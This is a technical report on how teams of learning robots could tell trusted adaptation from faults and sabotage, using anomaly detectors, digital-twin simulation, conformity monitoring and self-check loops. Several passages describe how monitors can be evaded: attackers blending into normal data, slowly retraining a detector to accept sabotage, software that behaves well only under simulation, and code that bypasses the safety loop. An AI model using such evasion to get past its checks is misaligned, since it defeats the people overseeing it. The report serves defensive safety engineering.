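# Telling trusted adaptation from faults and attacks in teams of learning robots

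## Why a change in behaviour is ambiguous

Robots that share a task have to predict one another. A robot running hand-written control software does much the same thing whenever it meets the same situation, so a teammate or a human supervisor can treat a departure from the pattern as a sign of trouble. Many newer robots run on learned controllers, which are programs that a learning algorithm has produced from data. These may keep changing after the robot enters service, because engineers send updates or the robot learns from its own work. Unexpected behaviour then becomes common, and some of it is what the engineers wanted. This makes it hard to tell at runtime (while the robot is operating) whether a change is an improvement, a fault or the effect of an attack.

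*A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots* (Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur, 2022) describes a small case that illustrates most of the problem. Two robots of different kinds are carrying a load together when an obstacle approaches, and they have to agree on a manoeuvre. Suppose we add to this scenario that one robot begins a turn its partner has never seen it make.

The robot may have learned a better turn from an overnight update whose new controller takes corners more tightly under load. Or its surroundings may have changed, for example if the floor is wet or its camera picks up a second obstacle that the load hides from its partner. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) lists altered operating conditions among the reasons robots have to adjust, along with the behaviour of other robots, animals and people, and missions that change while the robot is working. A worn wheel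 bearing may also be pulling the robot to the left whenever the load is heavy. Or somebody may have planted the turn, using code that came with an update months ago and runs when a heavy load and an approaching obstacle coincide.

During the few seconds that matter, the partner feels the same tug on the load and sees its teammate swing left in every case. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (Buhnova, 2022) describes the same problem on a highway. One vehicle in a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together to save fuel, suddenly brakes or accelerates and causes several crashes. The cause could be a fault or malicious intent in that vehicle. It could also be a logic bomb, hidden code that waits for a trigger, which an insider at the software provider might have put in the platooning software that the vehicle downloaded.

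### Deviation, adaptation, fault, failure

A deviation is a measurable difference between what a robot does and what others expected it to do. It doesn't imply that the robot did anything wrong, and its size depends on whose expectations are used. The engineer who updated the robot last night would not find its new behaviour odd, but a partner robot that still relies on last week's model of its teammate would measure a large deviation.

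The word "adaptation" is used loosely. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on human-robot interaction, uses it for a robot's capacity to modify its behaviour in response to its environment, the interaction or its own internal state. In this sense, a robot that lowers its voice in a noisy room is adapting, though it may only be following a fixed rule. The definition does not require the change to be beneficial. Simula's *RoboSAPIENS*, a project on safe robot adaptation, uses a stricter definition, under which a robot making a "true adaptation" keeps or raises its expected performance and stays at least as safe and robust as before. This excludes switching to degraded operation, such as returning to base slowly on a faulty wheel.

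In this report, a trusted adaptation is a change in behaviour that comes from an authorised process and keeps the robot within its safety requirements and its task. A change made by an intruder is not trusted even if it makes the robot drive better, and neither is an authorised update that makes the robot drop loads. The careful limp qualifies as long as the load stays level and the robot finishes the job.

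*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the usual vocabulary for what goes wrong. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never affect the delivered service. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the carrying case, the worn bearing is the fault, a wrong heading is the error, and the failure occurs when the load tips. A fault is dormant while it produces no error, and the input that activates it is its activation pattern.

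Under these definitions, people have to infer a fault, because they observe only the failure or, at best, the error. Avižienis and colleagues add that failures can be "subjective and disputable", because the specification may describe the system's proper function badly. A robot that makes a turn its written rules forbid may therefore be acting correctly.

Their taxonomy sorts faults from eight viewpoints, one of which is the objective of whoever introduced the fault, something a camera cannot record. It counts a planted logic bomb as a malicious fault. It is less confusing to use "fault" only for unintended defects in hardware, software or a learned model, and "malicious behaviour" for behaviour that someone has caused on purpose to harm the team or its task. They may do this through planted code, a hijacked command or a poisoned model, which is a learned controller whose training someone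 has corrupted.

### Inside an adapting robot

A robot's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into actions. In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) use policies typical of current practice. These take in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the state of the robot's body, and they output a short sequence of movements. The robot performs the beginning of the sequence, then looks again and makes a new plan. Each sequence starts as random noise that the program refines in steps, so the same policy can produce different motions in identical scenes. Retraining also changes the policy. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a human expert takes over when the robot nears the limit of its competence, and recordings of these interventions are used in the next round of training. A partner may therefore see the robot make a new turn because the starting noise differed,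 because some detail of the scene differed, or because retraining changed the policy.

The policy often sits inside a supervisory program that decides when the robot should change. The standard form of this program is the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge). As *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the robot collects data from its sensors, works out its current state and likely problems, chooses a response, and carries it out. The knowledge store holds past experience, environmental conditions and the results of earlier actions. A recent extension, MAPLE-K, adds a step called Legitimate between planning and execution to check that the planned change is safe.

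A digital twin is a simulation model of a robot that runs on live data from that robot. Cioroaica and colleagues propose running such twins faster than real time to vet a joint manoeuvre before the robots attempt it.

The explanations for a change in behaviour can overlap, because a fault can trigger an adaptation. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) presents a design in which the digital twin's detection of unexpected behaviour triggers the planning of an adaptation. Suppose two robots carrying a load together use this design. A bearing wears in one of them and the robot begins to drift. Its twin detects the drift, and the robot adopts a new way of turning that keeps the load level. Its partner now sees a deviation caused directly by a sound adaptation and indirectly by a fault. A supervisor needs to know about both, because the robot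 can carry on but also needs a new bearing.

### The argument of 2022

According to Cioroaica and colleagues, engineers mostly vouch for a robot by assuring a known behaviour in an uncertain environment. Someone specifies what the robot should do, and a monitor checks whether it does so. With a learning controller, there is no fixed behaviour to check against. Engineers expect and want it to give different outputs for the same inputs at different times, since a robot that meets a situation again ought to handle it better than before. The paper's central point is therefore that a deviation "is not necessarily an evidence of faulty behavior" and may equally be evidence that the controller has adapted.

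Updates also make a change in behaviour ambiguous, because they can carry sabotage as well as improvements. Cioroaica and colleagues think it very likely that intended faults will sooner or later enter a system with an update. A logic bomb can stay dormant until the moment that suits the attacker, so a robot's good behaviour so far is weak evidence of how it will behave next. The researchers conclude that no engineering solution could yet distinguish trusted sporadic adaptation in collaborating robots from sporadic software failure caused by intended malicious faults.

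That claim covers only the distinction between adaptation and sabotage. It leaves out faults such as a worn bearing, so the full problem includes at least one more possible cause. The claim is an informed judgement about the state of the field in 2022, based on a short literature survey in a paper that proposes a method but reports no experiments. A later survey by Sartaj and colleagues is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it. It still lists verifying adaptive behaviour under uncertainty as an open challenge, which is a related but broader problem.

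Freezing a robot's policy before it goes to work makes a deviation a warning sign again, and for some jobs this may be the right choice. But a frozen policy still responds to new inputs, such as wet floors and hidden obstacles, with new behaviour, so a changed environment remains a possible cause. Freezing also gives up the reason for using a learning robot. When a policy is updated, somebody usually knows, and the engineer who shipped the update could tell the robot's partner. But that information comes from outside the observed behaviour, which is still ambiguous on its own.

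### What an anomaly detector measures

The natural tool for surprises is an anomaly detector, a program that flags behaviour unlike a model of normal behaviour. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the standard definition. Write p⁺(x) for the probability density of an observation x when everything is normal. The set of anomalies is then

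A = { x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ }

where τ is a threshold low enough that normal operation rarely falls below it. In most applications nobody knows p⁺, so the detector has to learn an approximation from recordings of normal operation. Examples of anomalies are usually too rare and too varied to learn from.

The formula defines an anomaly using only the distribution of normal data. It has no term for what faults or attacks look like, or for whether the outcome is good or bad. Ruff and colleagues mention cancer patients who survive for a very long time, who are anomalies in this sense even though their outcome is good.

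*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a system that stores camera images while a robot performs its task, such as reaching for a door handle, under normal conditions. During later runs, the system flags any image whose distance from the nearest stored image exceeds a threshold. Another agent blocking the camera will trigger a flag, but so might a better route to the handle if it brings something new into view.

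Some researchers distinguish anomalies from outliers and novelties. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the difference with cats as the normal class. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different process, a rare breed of cat is an outlier, and a new breed is a novelty, which calls for updating the model to a "new normal". They then set the distinction aside because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. In the case of the two carriers, sabotage corresponds to the dog and a trusted adaptation to the new breed, but the detector puts both in the same category because adaptation also produces unfamiliar behaviour.

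A more sophisticated model of normal behaviour can avoid some false alarms by taking context into account. A daily mean temperature below freezing is anomalous in the Amazon rainforest but ordinary in Antarctica, and a turn that looks strange on an empty floor may be ordinary with an obstacle ahead. This works only if the detector has access to the relevant context, which the partner behind the load may not have. It doesn't help with the newly learned turn, because that turn is new in every context.

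Regular retraining can also keep the model up to date as the robot changes, an approach tried long ago in computer network security. *Comprehensive Security Framework for Global Threads Analysis* (2009) traces most false alarms in such systems to the evolution of normal behaviour. It explains that a model retrained too seldom misses legitimate change, while one retrained too often absorbs gradual change as normal. A patient attacker could use this drift to teach the detector that sabotage is normal. The same paper states that telling normal evolution from suspicious deviation is impossible without additional information and context. Yet it also assumes that an event is more likely to be malicious the further it lies from normal. For robots, that assumption looks unsafe in both directions, since a change the robot learned may lie far from any recorded behaviour, while one an attacker planted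 may lie close to it. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, warns that adversaries usually try to blend in with normal data, and that high accuracy at finding anomalies does not guarantee reliable detection of malicious activity.

Detecting a change in a partner's behaviour is still useful when the cause is unknown. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated two robot arms in a shared workspace, one of which could switch mid-task between helping, competing, blocking and doing almost nothing. When the other arm had some means of detecting the switch, collisions after it fell from 2.34 to 1.11 per episode on average. But their system chooses the partner's new type from a fixed list learned in training, and that list would not include a behaviour the partner has just learned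 from an update. Their second test, in the cooking game Overcooked, is harder because every type of partner, including the saboteur, cooperates in the same way until some point between steps 30 and 50. Before that point, an observer cannot identify the saboteur from its behaviour.

When a detector flags a change in behaviour, operators also need to know the reason for the flag. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) called in general terms for detectors that help explain how an anomaly arose and help distinguish potential hazards from negligible nuisances.

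### How far one more piece of evidence goes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector has flagged 100 deviations in a robot team, of which 90 are adaptations, 9 are faults and 1 is an attack. All 100 get the same flag, so the flag cannot distinguish between them. A supervisor who accepts them all as adaptations will be right 90% of the time but will miss every fault and the attack.

The supervisor now looks for an update record showing that someone changed this robot's software in a way that matches the new behaviour. Suppose such a record exists for 95% of adaptations, and the rest came from learning on the job that nobody logged. A matching record would also exist for 5% of faults, where a recent update happens to fit, and for 30% of attacks, where the attacker got the change into a regular update. To find the probability of each cause after the search, the supervisor uses Bayes'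 rule, multiplying the number of cases of each cause by the probability of the search result under that cause, then dividing by the sum of these products. If the supervisor finds no record, the calculation is as follows.

| Cause | Flagged cases | Chance that a record exists | Cases without a record | Share of cases without a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 90 | 95% | 4.50 | 33% |
| Fault | 9 | 5% | 8.55 | 62% |
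| Attack | 1 | 30% | 0.70 | 5% |
| Total | 100 | | 13.75 | 100% |

The missing record lowers the probability of adaptation from 90% to one third and makes a fault the most likely cause. But a supervisor who stops the robot on this evidence will stop a useful adaptation one time in three, and one who calls a mechanic will miss an attack one time in twenty.

A missing record is 19 times as probable under a fault as under an adaptation (95% against 5%), so it separates those two well. It barely separates a fault from an attack, because the ratio there is only about 1.4 (95% against 70%). When a record is present, the probability of adaptation rises to about 99%, but attacks make up 40% of the few remaining bad cases, up from 10% before the record was checked, because attackers have a motive to make sure a record exists. These numbers are invented, and others would give different percentages.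 In general, though, evidence shifts the odds between two causes only as far as its probability differs between them, and unfamiliar behaviour alone can be almost equally probable under both.

Adding a second detector that learned from the same recordings does not help much either, because it will mostly flag the same turns. Interpreting the flag requires a second kind of evidence, one that can differ depending on the cause and does not repeat what the detector has already registered. The candidates are simulation of the changed behaviour, comparison with teammates, a learned prediction of what the robot should be doing, signals from inside the robot's controller, and provenance, which is the record of where a change to the robot's software or model came from and who authorised it.

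## Testing a change in simulation before the robot carries it out

An anomaly detector compares a robot's movements with its past movements. A simulation can add evidence about what a movement would lead to, even if the movement is unfamiliar. If the two carriers could simulate the strange left turn before moving, using a model of the floor, the load and the obstacle, they would find out whether the load stays level.

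Two groups of researchers have based designs on this idea, for different purposes. Cioroaica and colleagues, whose work the EU project BIECO supported, want to predict what a partner running unknown software is about to do. RoboSAPIENS, an EU project that began in January 2024, aims to have a robot check its own proposed changes before it makes them.

### Simulating the joint manoeuvre

The 2022 method has a learning phase, a prediction phase and a collaborative reaction phase. In the learning phase, each robot collects live data about itself and its surroundings. It then picks the models that suit the situation, a step the paper calls framing. This phase does not train a controller. Suppose the obstacle approaching our two carriers is a forklift. For a joint turn under load, timing probably matters most, since the load will twist if the front robot starts turning well before the rear one.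 The robots send the chosen models and the live data to a remote computer.

In the prediction phase, that computer runs the models of both robots together and records how the manoeuvre unfolds. The researchers call this record an image. A program called the Safety Evaluator compares the image with a list of safety claims and goals. For the carriers, the conditions might be that the load tilts by no more than five degrees and the forklift stays at least half a metre away. The collaborative reaction phase, in which the robots receive the command and turn together, begins only if the image meets these conditions. If no available configuration meets the goals, the controller switches to a fail-safe mode.

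The robots also keep the manoeuvres that have passed. When another forklift approaches from the same side, they can react at once without a new simulation if the situation is similar enough to the old one. In the paper, a component called conformity monitoring judges this similarity, which is one of its two functions.

The simulated tests have to run quickly. Suppose the robots have half a second to decide and want to try ten versions of a turn that takes four seconds. A computer that runs the versions one after another must simulate 40 seconds of motion in half a second, or 80 times faster than real time. A detailed physical simulation of two robots and a load may not run that fast.

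Cioroaica and colleagues therefore propose specialised digital twins that each model only one concern. A temporal model covers the software's timing, a functional model covers how components affect each other, and a communication model covers the messages between them. Engineers can also choose how much detail to include, from a table of inputs and outputs to the full implementation.

However, each twin can reveal only problems in the aspect of the system it models. A timing model might show that the rear robot will react too late, but it can't show that a wheel will slip. Under the paper's approach, engineers would derive the models from the services a component offers, its timing requirements and their own understanding of how the robot works. This is reasonable for hand-written software, but it's less clear how anyone would write a short, faithful model of a policy that turns camera images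 into movements. The paper lists the choice and design of these abstractions among the challenges still to be solved.

The off-board computer sends each robot a range of acceptable movements and a minimum set of safe actions in case an obstacle suddenly appears. The robot makes the final decision, because the risk of a plan depends on what is happening around the robot at that moment. In our example, the carriers might be allowed to turn with a radius of between 1.5 and 2 metres. If a person then steps out from behind a shelf, the carriers can brake without first contacting the off-board computer.

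### Comparing the real turn with the simulated one

An approved simulation covers only the behaviour in the model. If somebody has hidden a logic bomb in the front robot's software, the model its supplier delivered will presumably not contain it, and the simulated turn will look fine. Conformity monitoring therefore also compares what the robot does with what it did in the approved simulation.

The software may be a black box whose internal states its partner cannot inspect, so the monitor records the order, type and name of the events that appear where components communicate. Cioroaica and colleagues single out decision events, which cross the boundary of a component, such as a command from one component to another to increase speed. The simulation produces an expected sequence of these events, and the monitor checks the real sequence against it.

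Suppose the approved sequence for the carriers is to slow down, turn left and resume speed. If the planted code makes one carrier skip the first step and accelerate into the turn, its actions no longer match the sequence and its partner can react. The partner can react only after the sabotage has begun, so the method limits the damage but does not prevent the attack.

A robot with a worn bearing may leave the predicted path even though its commands match the signature perfectly. Comparing the commands and the path separately would reveal this pattern, which suggests that the software is making its usual decisions and the trouble lies in the robot's body or its surroundings. It wouldn't show which of the two is the cause, since a wet floor could have the same effect. The paper says only that a deviation from the signature indicates a change in internal conditions, external conditions or both.

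The new turn introduced by an overnight update is the most awkward case. If the supplier delivers a new model with the update, the robots can simulate the turn, approve it and recognise it when it happens. If the supplier forgets the model, the partner sees a mismatch, just as it would under an attack.

The monitor's usefulness as a fault alarm therefore depends on how diligently people update the models. In the earlier example of a hundred flagged deviations, 90 are adaptations, 9 are faults and 1 is an attack. Suppose that 95% of faults and 90% of attacks produce a mismatch; these rates, like the earlier ones, are invented. If suppliers deliver a current model for 80% of adaptations, the other 18 adaptations also produce mismatches. Adaptations then make up about two thirds of all mismatches and faults about 31%. If suppliers deliver a current model for 99% of adaptations, adaptations make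 up only about 9% of mismatches and faults about 83%.

The 2022 paper is a vision paper and reports no tests of these ideas. The simulation platform it builds on could already test cooperative control algorithms that avoid static obstacles, but the researchers were still implementing the runtime method. They planned a qualitative study of its feasibility, then a quantitative one.

### Drones that declare their behaviour

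Two of the three researchers developed the idea further for drones. In *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023), one drone hands its digital twin directly to another. The twin serves as a declaration of how the first drone will behave, and the second checks the first drone's behavior against it. The researchers want this check to measure honesty (whether a drone does what it declared) and openness (whether it discloses its intentions).

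Their example of a twin is a finite-state machine, a diagram of the conditions a drone can be in and the moves allowed between them. It has 23 states, including object detection, right turn, emergency brake and maintaining distance. From object detection, the drone may stop, follow a contingency plan or change lanes. The description gives no direct route from object detection to acceleration, so a drone that detected an obstacle and immediately sped up would break its declaration. The other drone could then avoid it, slow down or stop.

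The states come from a safety analysis called STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), in which engineers look for control actions that become dangerous when missing, wrong or badly timed. One of the resulting requirements is a minimum separation of 40 metres between drones. The drone also broadcasts its expected future positions, so its neighbours can compare them with its actual flight.

A state machine like this is small enough to exchange and check in flight, and a person can read it. But Iqbal and colleagues demonstrate theirs by walking through a delivery scenario, and don't measure how many faults or attacks it would catch. Their state machine is also fixed, so a drone that learns a better way around obstacles would count as dishonest until somebody updates it.

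### Simulating the neighbours on board

Robots can also simulate one another without a cloud or a specially written model. Alan Millard, Jon Timmis and Alan Winfield proposed that each robot in a swarm carry a simulator and a copy of the controller that its neighbours should be running. The robot observes where a neighbour is, simulates the copied controller from that position, and checks whether the neighbour ends up roughly where it did in the simulation.

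*Run-Time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2014) tested this comparison on a robot with a simple obstacle-avoidance controller and a partly failed motor. Even a healthy robot gradually drifted away from its simulated copy, because no simulator captures friction and sensor noise exactly. To limit this drift, the researchers restarted the simulation at intervals from the robot's real position. A short interval gives a weak motor little time to cause a noticeable difference, while a long one lets healthy robots drift far enough to cause false alarms. The researchers found no easy way to choose the interval.

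Danesh Tarapore and colleagues, who work on immune-inspired detection in swarms, objected that models of this kind require someone to know in advance what correct behaviour looks like. That requirement may be easy to meet for a swarm of identical robots with fixed software, but it is hard to meet for robots that learn, because a model running last week's copy of a robot's controller will predict the turn the robot would have made last week.

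Each robot could fix this by sending its teammates a fresh copy of its controller after every update, which would let them recognise the new turn. But if the update contains a logic bomb, the copy contains it too, so the simulated robot will misbehave exactly when the real one does and the two will match. A faithful copy is therefore good for finding hardware faults, but it is unlikely to expose planted code unless somebody happens to simulate the triggering conditions and also checks whether the simulated outcome is safe. A model that engineers write separately, as in the 2022 method, has a better chance of exposing planted code because it doesn't inherit the contents of the controller, but it is also more likely to be out of date.

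### Making a robot check its own plan

Larsen, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations*, set out the plan for RoboSAPIENS, a project that approaches the problem from inside the robot. They say that European machinery rules prevent the legal use of any robot with a learned element in its control system, which they consider too strict. They hypothesize that engineers can, in some cases, provide enough evidence that such a robot is safe.

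The first safeguard is the Legitimate step of the MAPLE-K loop. Suppose the rear carrier keeps drifting to the left and its loop has planned a compensating turn. Before the robot uses the new turn, the Legitimate step tests whether the robot can still safely do everything expected of it, under assumptions the engineers have written down. The step runs virtual experiments in a digital twin and, where necessary, experiments on the real robot. If the plan fails these tests, the loop has to find another.

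Baxter, van Acker and colleagues explain in *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software* why this step should be separate from planning. A planner may use a neural network, which can find creative solutions but cannot always guarantee that they meet safety requirements. They conclude that a neural network must not perform the Legitimate step. Another loop may also modify the planner over time, but nothing may modify the Legitimate step this way. A robot that could relax its own safety check might learn to approve any change.

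RoboSAPIENS also places a trustworthiness checker between the whole loop and the robot's control software. Larsen and colleagues argue that the checker is needed even after the Legitimate step has approved a plan, because the approval depends on assumptions that can be wrong. If the Legitimate step simulates the compensating turn on a dry floor and the real floor is wet, it can approve a dangerous plan. The checker consists of monitors that enforce basic rules regardless of the loop's output. For the carriers, a rule might limit the tilt of the load. The checker also has to establish that the loop carried out its tests, for example by requiring a verification certificate.

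The checker is also needed when the loop doesn't have enough data to decide what caused an anomaly and the robot has to experiment. For example, the rear carrier could put down the load and drive a few slow turns in each direction. If it still pulls to the left when empty, the new policy for turning under load is a less likely explanation. An experiment like this can be risky too. The project's example is a ship that must sail a zigzag course to collect data, which is safe only with enough clear water around it. The checker has to make sure that the conditions are right for the experiment.

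The two safeguards can still fail together. Larsen and colleagues put "guarantee" in quotation marks and explain that if the sensor data are wrong, the robot's picture of the world will be wrong too. A checker that reads the same faulty tilt sensor as the Legitimate step will not detect that the load is tilting.

#### The TurtleBot experiments

The project's academic test case is the TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot for research and teaching. It navigates with a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The original plan was for it to handle several surprises, including an obstructed lidar, uneven floors that drain the battery faster in some places, and areas of strong vibration that it should avoid when carrying a load.

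Baxter and colleagues built the loop for the obstructed lidar. Dirt on the sensor hides part of the robot's surroundings, so the robot may navigate by an incomplete or outdated map. Their program averages the last several scans to estimate which directions the robot cannot see. It then plans the shortest series of spins that will let the robot look into the hidden regions as it moves. The Legitimate step checks the plan, and if the plan is rejected, the robot uses a default plan known to be safe. The computationally demanding part of the software can run on a separate computer connected to the robot wirelessly.

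The team first tried this in simulation with artificial obstructions and then on the physical robot. It worked in many situations with heavy obstruction, though the robot moved more slowly. Unlike the simulated robot, the real one spun to look around obstructions when nothing was in the way, because noise in the lidar data looked like small, brief obstructions. The sensor's driver software also departed from the standard specification, which made it hard to distinguish a blocked view from an object that was out of range. The researchers attribute both problems to differences between the simulated lidar and the real one, and expect better checks on the incoming data to solve them.

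This is useful evidence that the loop can run on a real robot. It is weaker evidence about the Legitimate step, because the paper does not report success rates, how often the step rejected a plan, or whether those rejections were correct. The experiment did not include uneven floors.

The needless spins, though, would pass a safety check, because each came from an authorised process and spinning in open space is harmless. The mistake was in the diagnosis that led to the plan. A teammate watching the robot would see a deviation that is safe and legitimate but has no good reason behind it. The Legitimate step tests whether a response is safe, so it can pass a safe response to a problem that does not exist.

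#### The robot fleet

The case closest to a team is a fleet of mobile robots from the company PAL Robotics on a factory floor. A robot may drop out because its battery is low, lose contact with the fleet's management software, or break down and block an emergency exit. Under Larsen and colleagues' plan, such an event triggers a MAPLE-K loop for the whole fleet. The loop reassigns tasks and routes using a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate schedules by repeated selection and variation. A simulation checks the new schedule before the fleet manager adopts it. Each robot also has its own loop for keeping a socially acceptable distance from people.

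Progress has been gradual. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) described the project as still in its early phase, with partners building the loop into their robots. The same summer, *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) described a mobile robot that the project planned to equip with the loop, and a way to generate difficult simulated scenarios for testing the Legitimate step. A year later, *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) used the fleet as a case for studying uncertainty. In that fleet, one planner finds routes on a fixed map and another continually adjusts each robot's path around moving obstacles. Fraunhofer IFF, one of the project's partners, calls the results so far encouraging in its announcement *reliable adaptable robotics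 for industry* and says that testing in real factories will increase in the coming months.

The clearest measurements concern the earlier steps of the loop, which detect that something has changed. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* reports tests on one PAL robot in a simulated office. The digital twin is a neural network trained on normal runs to forecast the robot's position. It also reconstructs its own forecast, and a large reconstruction error is a sign that the forecast lies outside what it has learned. The researchers added random noise to the robot's measurements of its own motion for 80 seconds and checked whether the twin flagged that period.

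The twin scored 96.5% on AUROC, a measure on which guessing gets 50% and perfect separation gets 100%. A simpler method that used only the forecasting error scored 96.6%. The twin did better on the F1 score, with 89% against 84% for the simpler method. F1 depends on the alarm threshold in use and penalises both missed events and false alarms. The twin's advantage was much larger on simulated ships in wind, waves and currents, where the F1 scores were 94% and 64%. The researchers suspect that the robot's twin was overconfident, because it never marked a verdict as uncertain.

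Every abnormal event in these tests was a disturbance, either sensor noise or bad weather, and none was a robot doing something new and better. The scores therefore measure how well a twin detects disturbances, not how many useful adaptations it would also flag. The researchers name the Legitimate step as future work.

They also had trouble collecting data from a real robot. Deliberately disturbing its sensors or motors could be dangerous, so they suggest changing the environment instead, for example with sandy or oily floors or panes of glass. The danger may partly explain why measurements on physical robots are so scarce.

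### What each check would notice

The 2022 method helps a robot judge a partner whose software it cannot inspect, while RoboSAPIENS helps it judge a plan produced by its own loop. The table compares the two methods on the possible reasons for the strange left turn. Neither group has run this test, so the table shows what the designs imply.

| Why the robot swings left | Partner compares it with an approved model | Robot checks its own plan |
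|---|---|---|
| Its loop devised a better turn and its model is current | The turn passes in simulation and the real turn matches | The turn passes if it is safe in simulation |
| Its loop devised a better turn and its model is old | Mismatch, as in an attack | The turn passes, since the partner's old model plays no part |
| A bearing is worn | Commands match but the path does not | There is no plan to check until the loop notices the drift and responds |
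| Someone planted the turn | Mismatch once the code runs | There is no plan to check, because the code bypasses the loop |

The last row shows the main weakness of self-checking as a defence against sabotage. The Legitimate step examines changes that come through the loop, and an attacker has no reason to send changes that way. The trustworthiness checker could still help if it also watched commands from outside the loop, but Larsen and colleagues describe it as guarding the exchange between the loop and the robot. The project's aim is safe adaptation, which is a different task from catching intruders.

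The second row shows the corresponding weakness of judging from outside. A partner with an old model will treat a valid turn as a breach of contract. The two designs could complement each other here. A robot that has approved a new turn in its own Legitimate step could send its partner the updated model and the test results, and the partner could rerun the simulation before the turn takes place. The partner would then have to decide whether to trust the robot's model, but it could at least check whether the robot follows it.

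### When the simulation is wrong

Every method in this section depends on a model that resembles reality in the respects that matter to the test. *EAST* (2026), a study that deliberately introduces faults into simulated robots, lists contact forces, sensing and controller timing among the things that can differ on physical hardware. All three matter when two robots sense each other through a shared load.

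Errors can also grow as the simulation proceeds, because each predicted step is the starting point for the next. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, study this in simulated networks of interacting agents. They approximate the error after step k as

e_k = J_k e_{k−1} + d

where J_k describes how strongly the prediction responds to small changes and d is the new error that each step adds. Suppose, to simplify, that J is a single number, the first error is 1 centimetre and each step adds 0.2 centimetres. After 20 steps, the error is about 1.9 centimetres if J is 0.9, because the system damps its errors. If J is 1.1, the error is about 18 centimetres. A small difference in how the robots react to each other can decide whether a simulated gap of 10 centimetres means anything.

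Nguyen and Nguyen used such estimates to predict when a twin's forecast would fail. In larger networks of coupled oscillators, their method scored 0.09 to 0.13 higher on their measure of detection quality than a comparison method that lacked the information. It brought no gain in networks whose agents settle towards agreement, where errors die out. When they gave the comparison method the same information, the remaining advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

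They also used twins to choose among possible changes to a network, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best one. With a simplified twin of the oscillators, choosing the change with the best predicted outcome gave a shortfall of 0.019, compared with 0.090 for a random choice. Choosing the change whose course the twin could track most accurately gave 0.173, which is worse than random. A rough model can apparently still rank options well, which is encouraging for the specialised twins of 2022. But a ranking is not enough for a safety check, because even the best of ten possible turns may tip the load. The networks were also abstract, and nobody has shown that two robots with a crate behave like coupled oscillators.

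One way to handle model error is to keep correcting the model. *SimEX* (2026) describes a system that replays each real run of a robot in simulation. If the two don't match, a coding agent adjusts the simulator and replays the run. The system then tests possible improvements to the robot's software in simulation before the next real attempt, and weighs each result by how much mismatch remains.

This works well for improving a robot's skills, but it can hide faults. If the simulator is adjusted until it matches a robot with a worn bearing, the mismatch that would have revealed the wear disappears. It would be better to keep a record of the corrections. If the simulator can suddenly reproduce yesterday's run only with a weaker left wheel, the fault is probably there.

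Another response is to treat the model's values as uncertain. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a twin to help a robot decide where to put objects down. The twin draws four sets of plausible values for properties such as mass and friction, and simulates the placement with each. The carriers could do the same and approve a turn only if it is safe for every plausible level of floor slipperiness. This protects against wrong values but not against something the model leaves out, such as the noise that made the TurtleBot spin.

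Researchers can also measure how well simulated success predicts real success. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) compares the success rates of several versions of a robot's policy in a digital twin and on the real robot, and recommends using the twin to screen policies before selective tests on hardware. It seems right to limit the twin to screening, because a success rate averages over many attempts, while a team facing a forklift needs to know whether one particular attempt will succeed.

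The tests may be poor even if the model is good. *UAMTERS* (2026) notes that the Legitimate step depends on its collection of test cases, and that most researchers generate such cases without checking how good they are. It proposes mutation analysis, in which engineers deliberately introduce errors into the robot's software and count how many the tests catch. If the tests miss most of these errors, passing them says little about a new turn. Cioroaica and colleagues add that malicious software might detect a simulation and behave well only there, which is a reason to keep monitoring a robot after its behaviour has passed.

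### Delay and gradual change

More careful simulation takes longer. Trying each of ten turns on four possible floors means 40 runs, and to do them one after another in our half-second, the computer now has to simulate at 320 times real time. Cloud computers can do the runs in parallel, but the robot then depends on a good connection.

A faster simulation doesn't help if its information is old. In *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, the system updates the positions of objects only once every two to three seconds, which accounts for most of the lag between the real scene and the twin. A forklift approaching at one metre per second moves two or three metres between updates, so even if the twin computed a turn instantly, it could be using a position the forklift has already left.

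The best reply is to simulate as much as possible beforehand. The carriers can simulate their common manoeuvres while they are charging and store the ones that pass, as the 2022 method allows. During the job, they then only have to recognise the situation. The robot can also still brake on its own, so a late answer from the cloud delays the work but need not cause a collision. None of this helps when a partner makes a sudden move that nobody has simulated. The team then needs a fallback controller, a simple and well-tested program that takes over.

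The Legitimate step approves or rejects a plan, and the 2022 method approves or rejects a manoeuvre, so both need a definite change to test. A robot that learns gradually, adjusting its policy slightly after every trip, never makes such a change. Suppose the rule is to run a new simulation whenever the robot's heading in a standard turn differs by more than two degrees from the day before. If the heading shifts by a tenth of a degree each day, the rule will never trigger a new simulation, even though after 40 days the heading is four degrees away from the one that passed.

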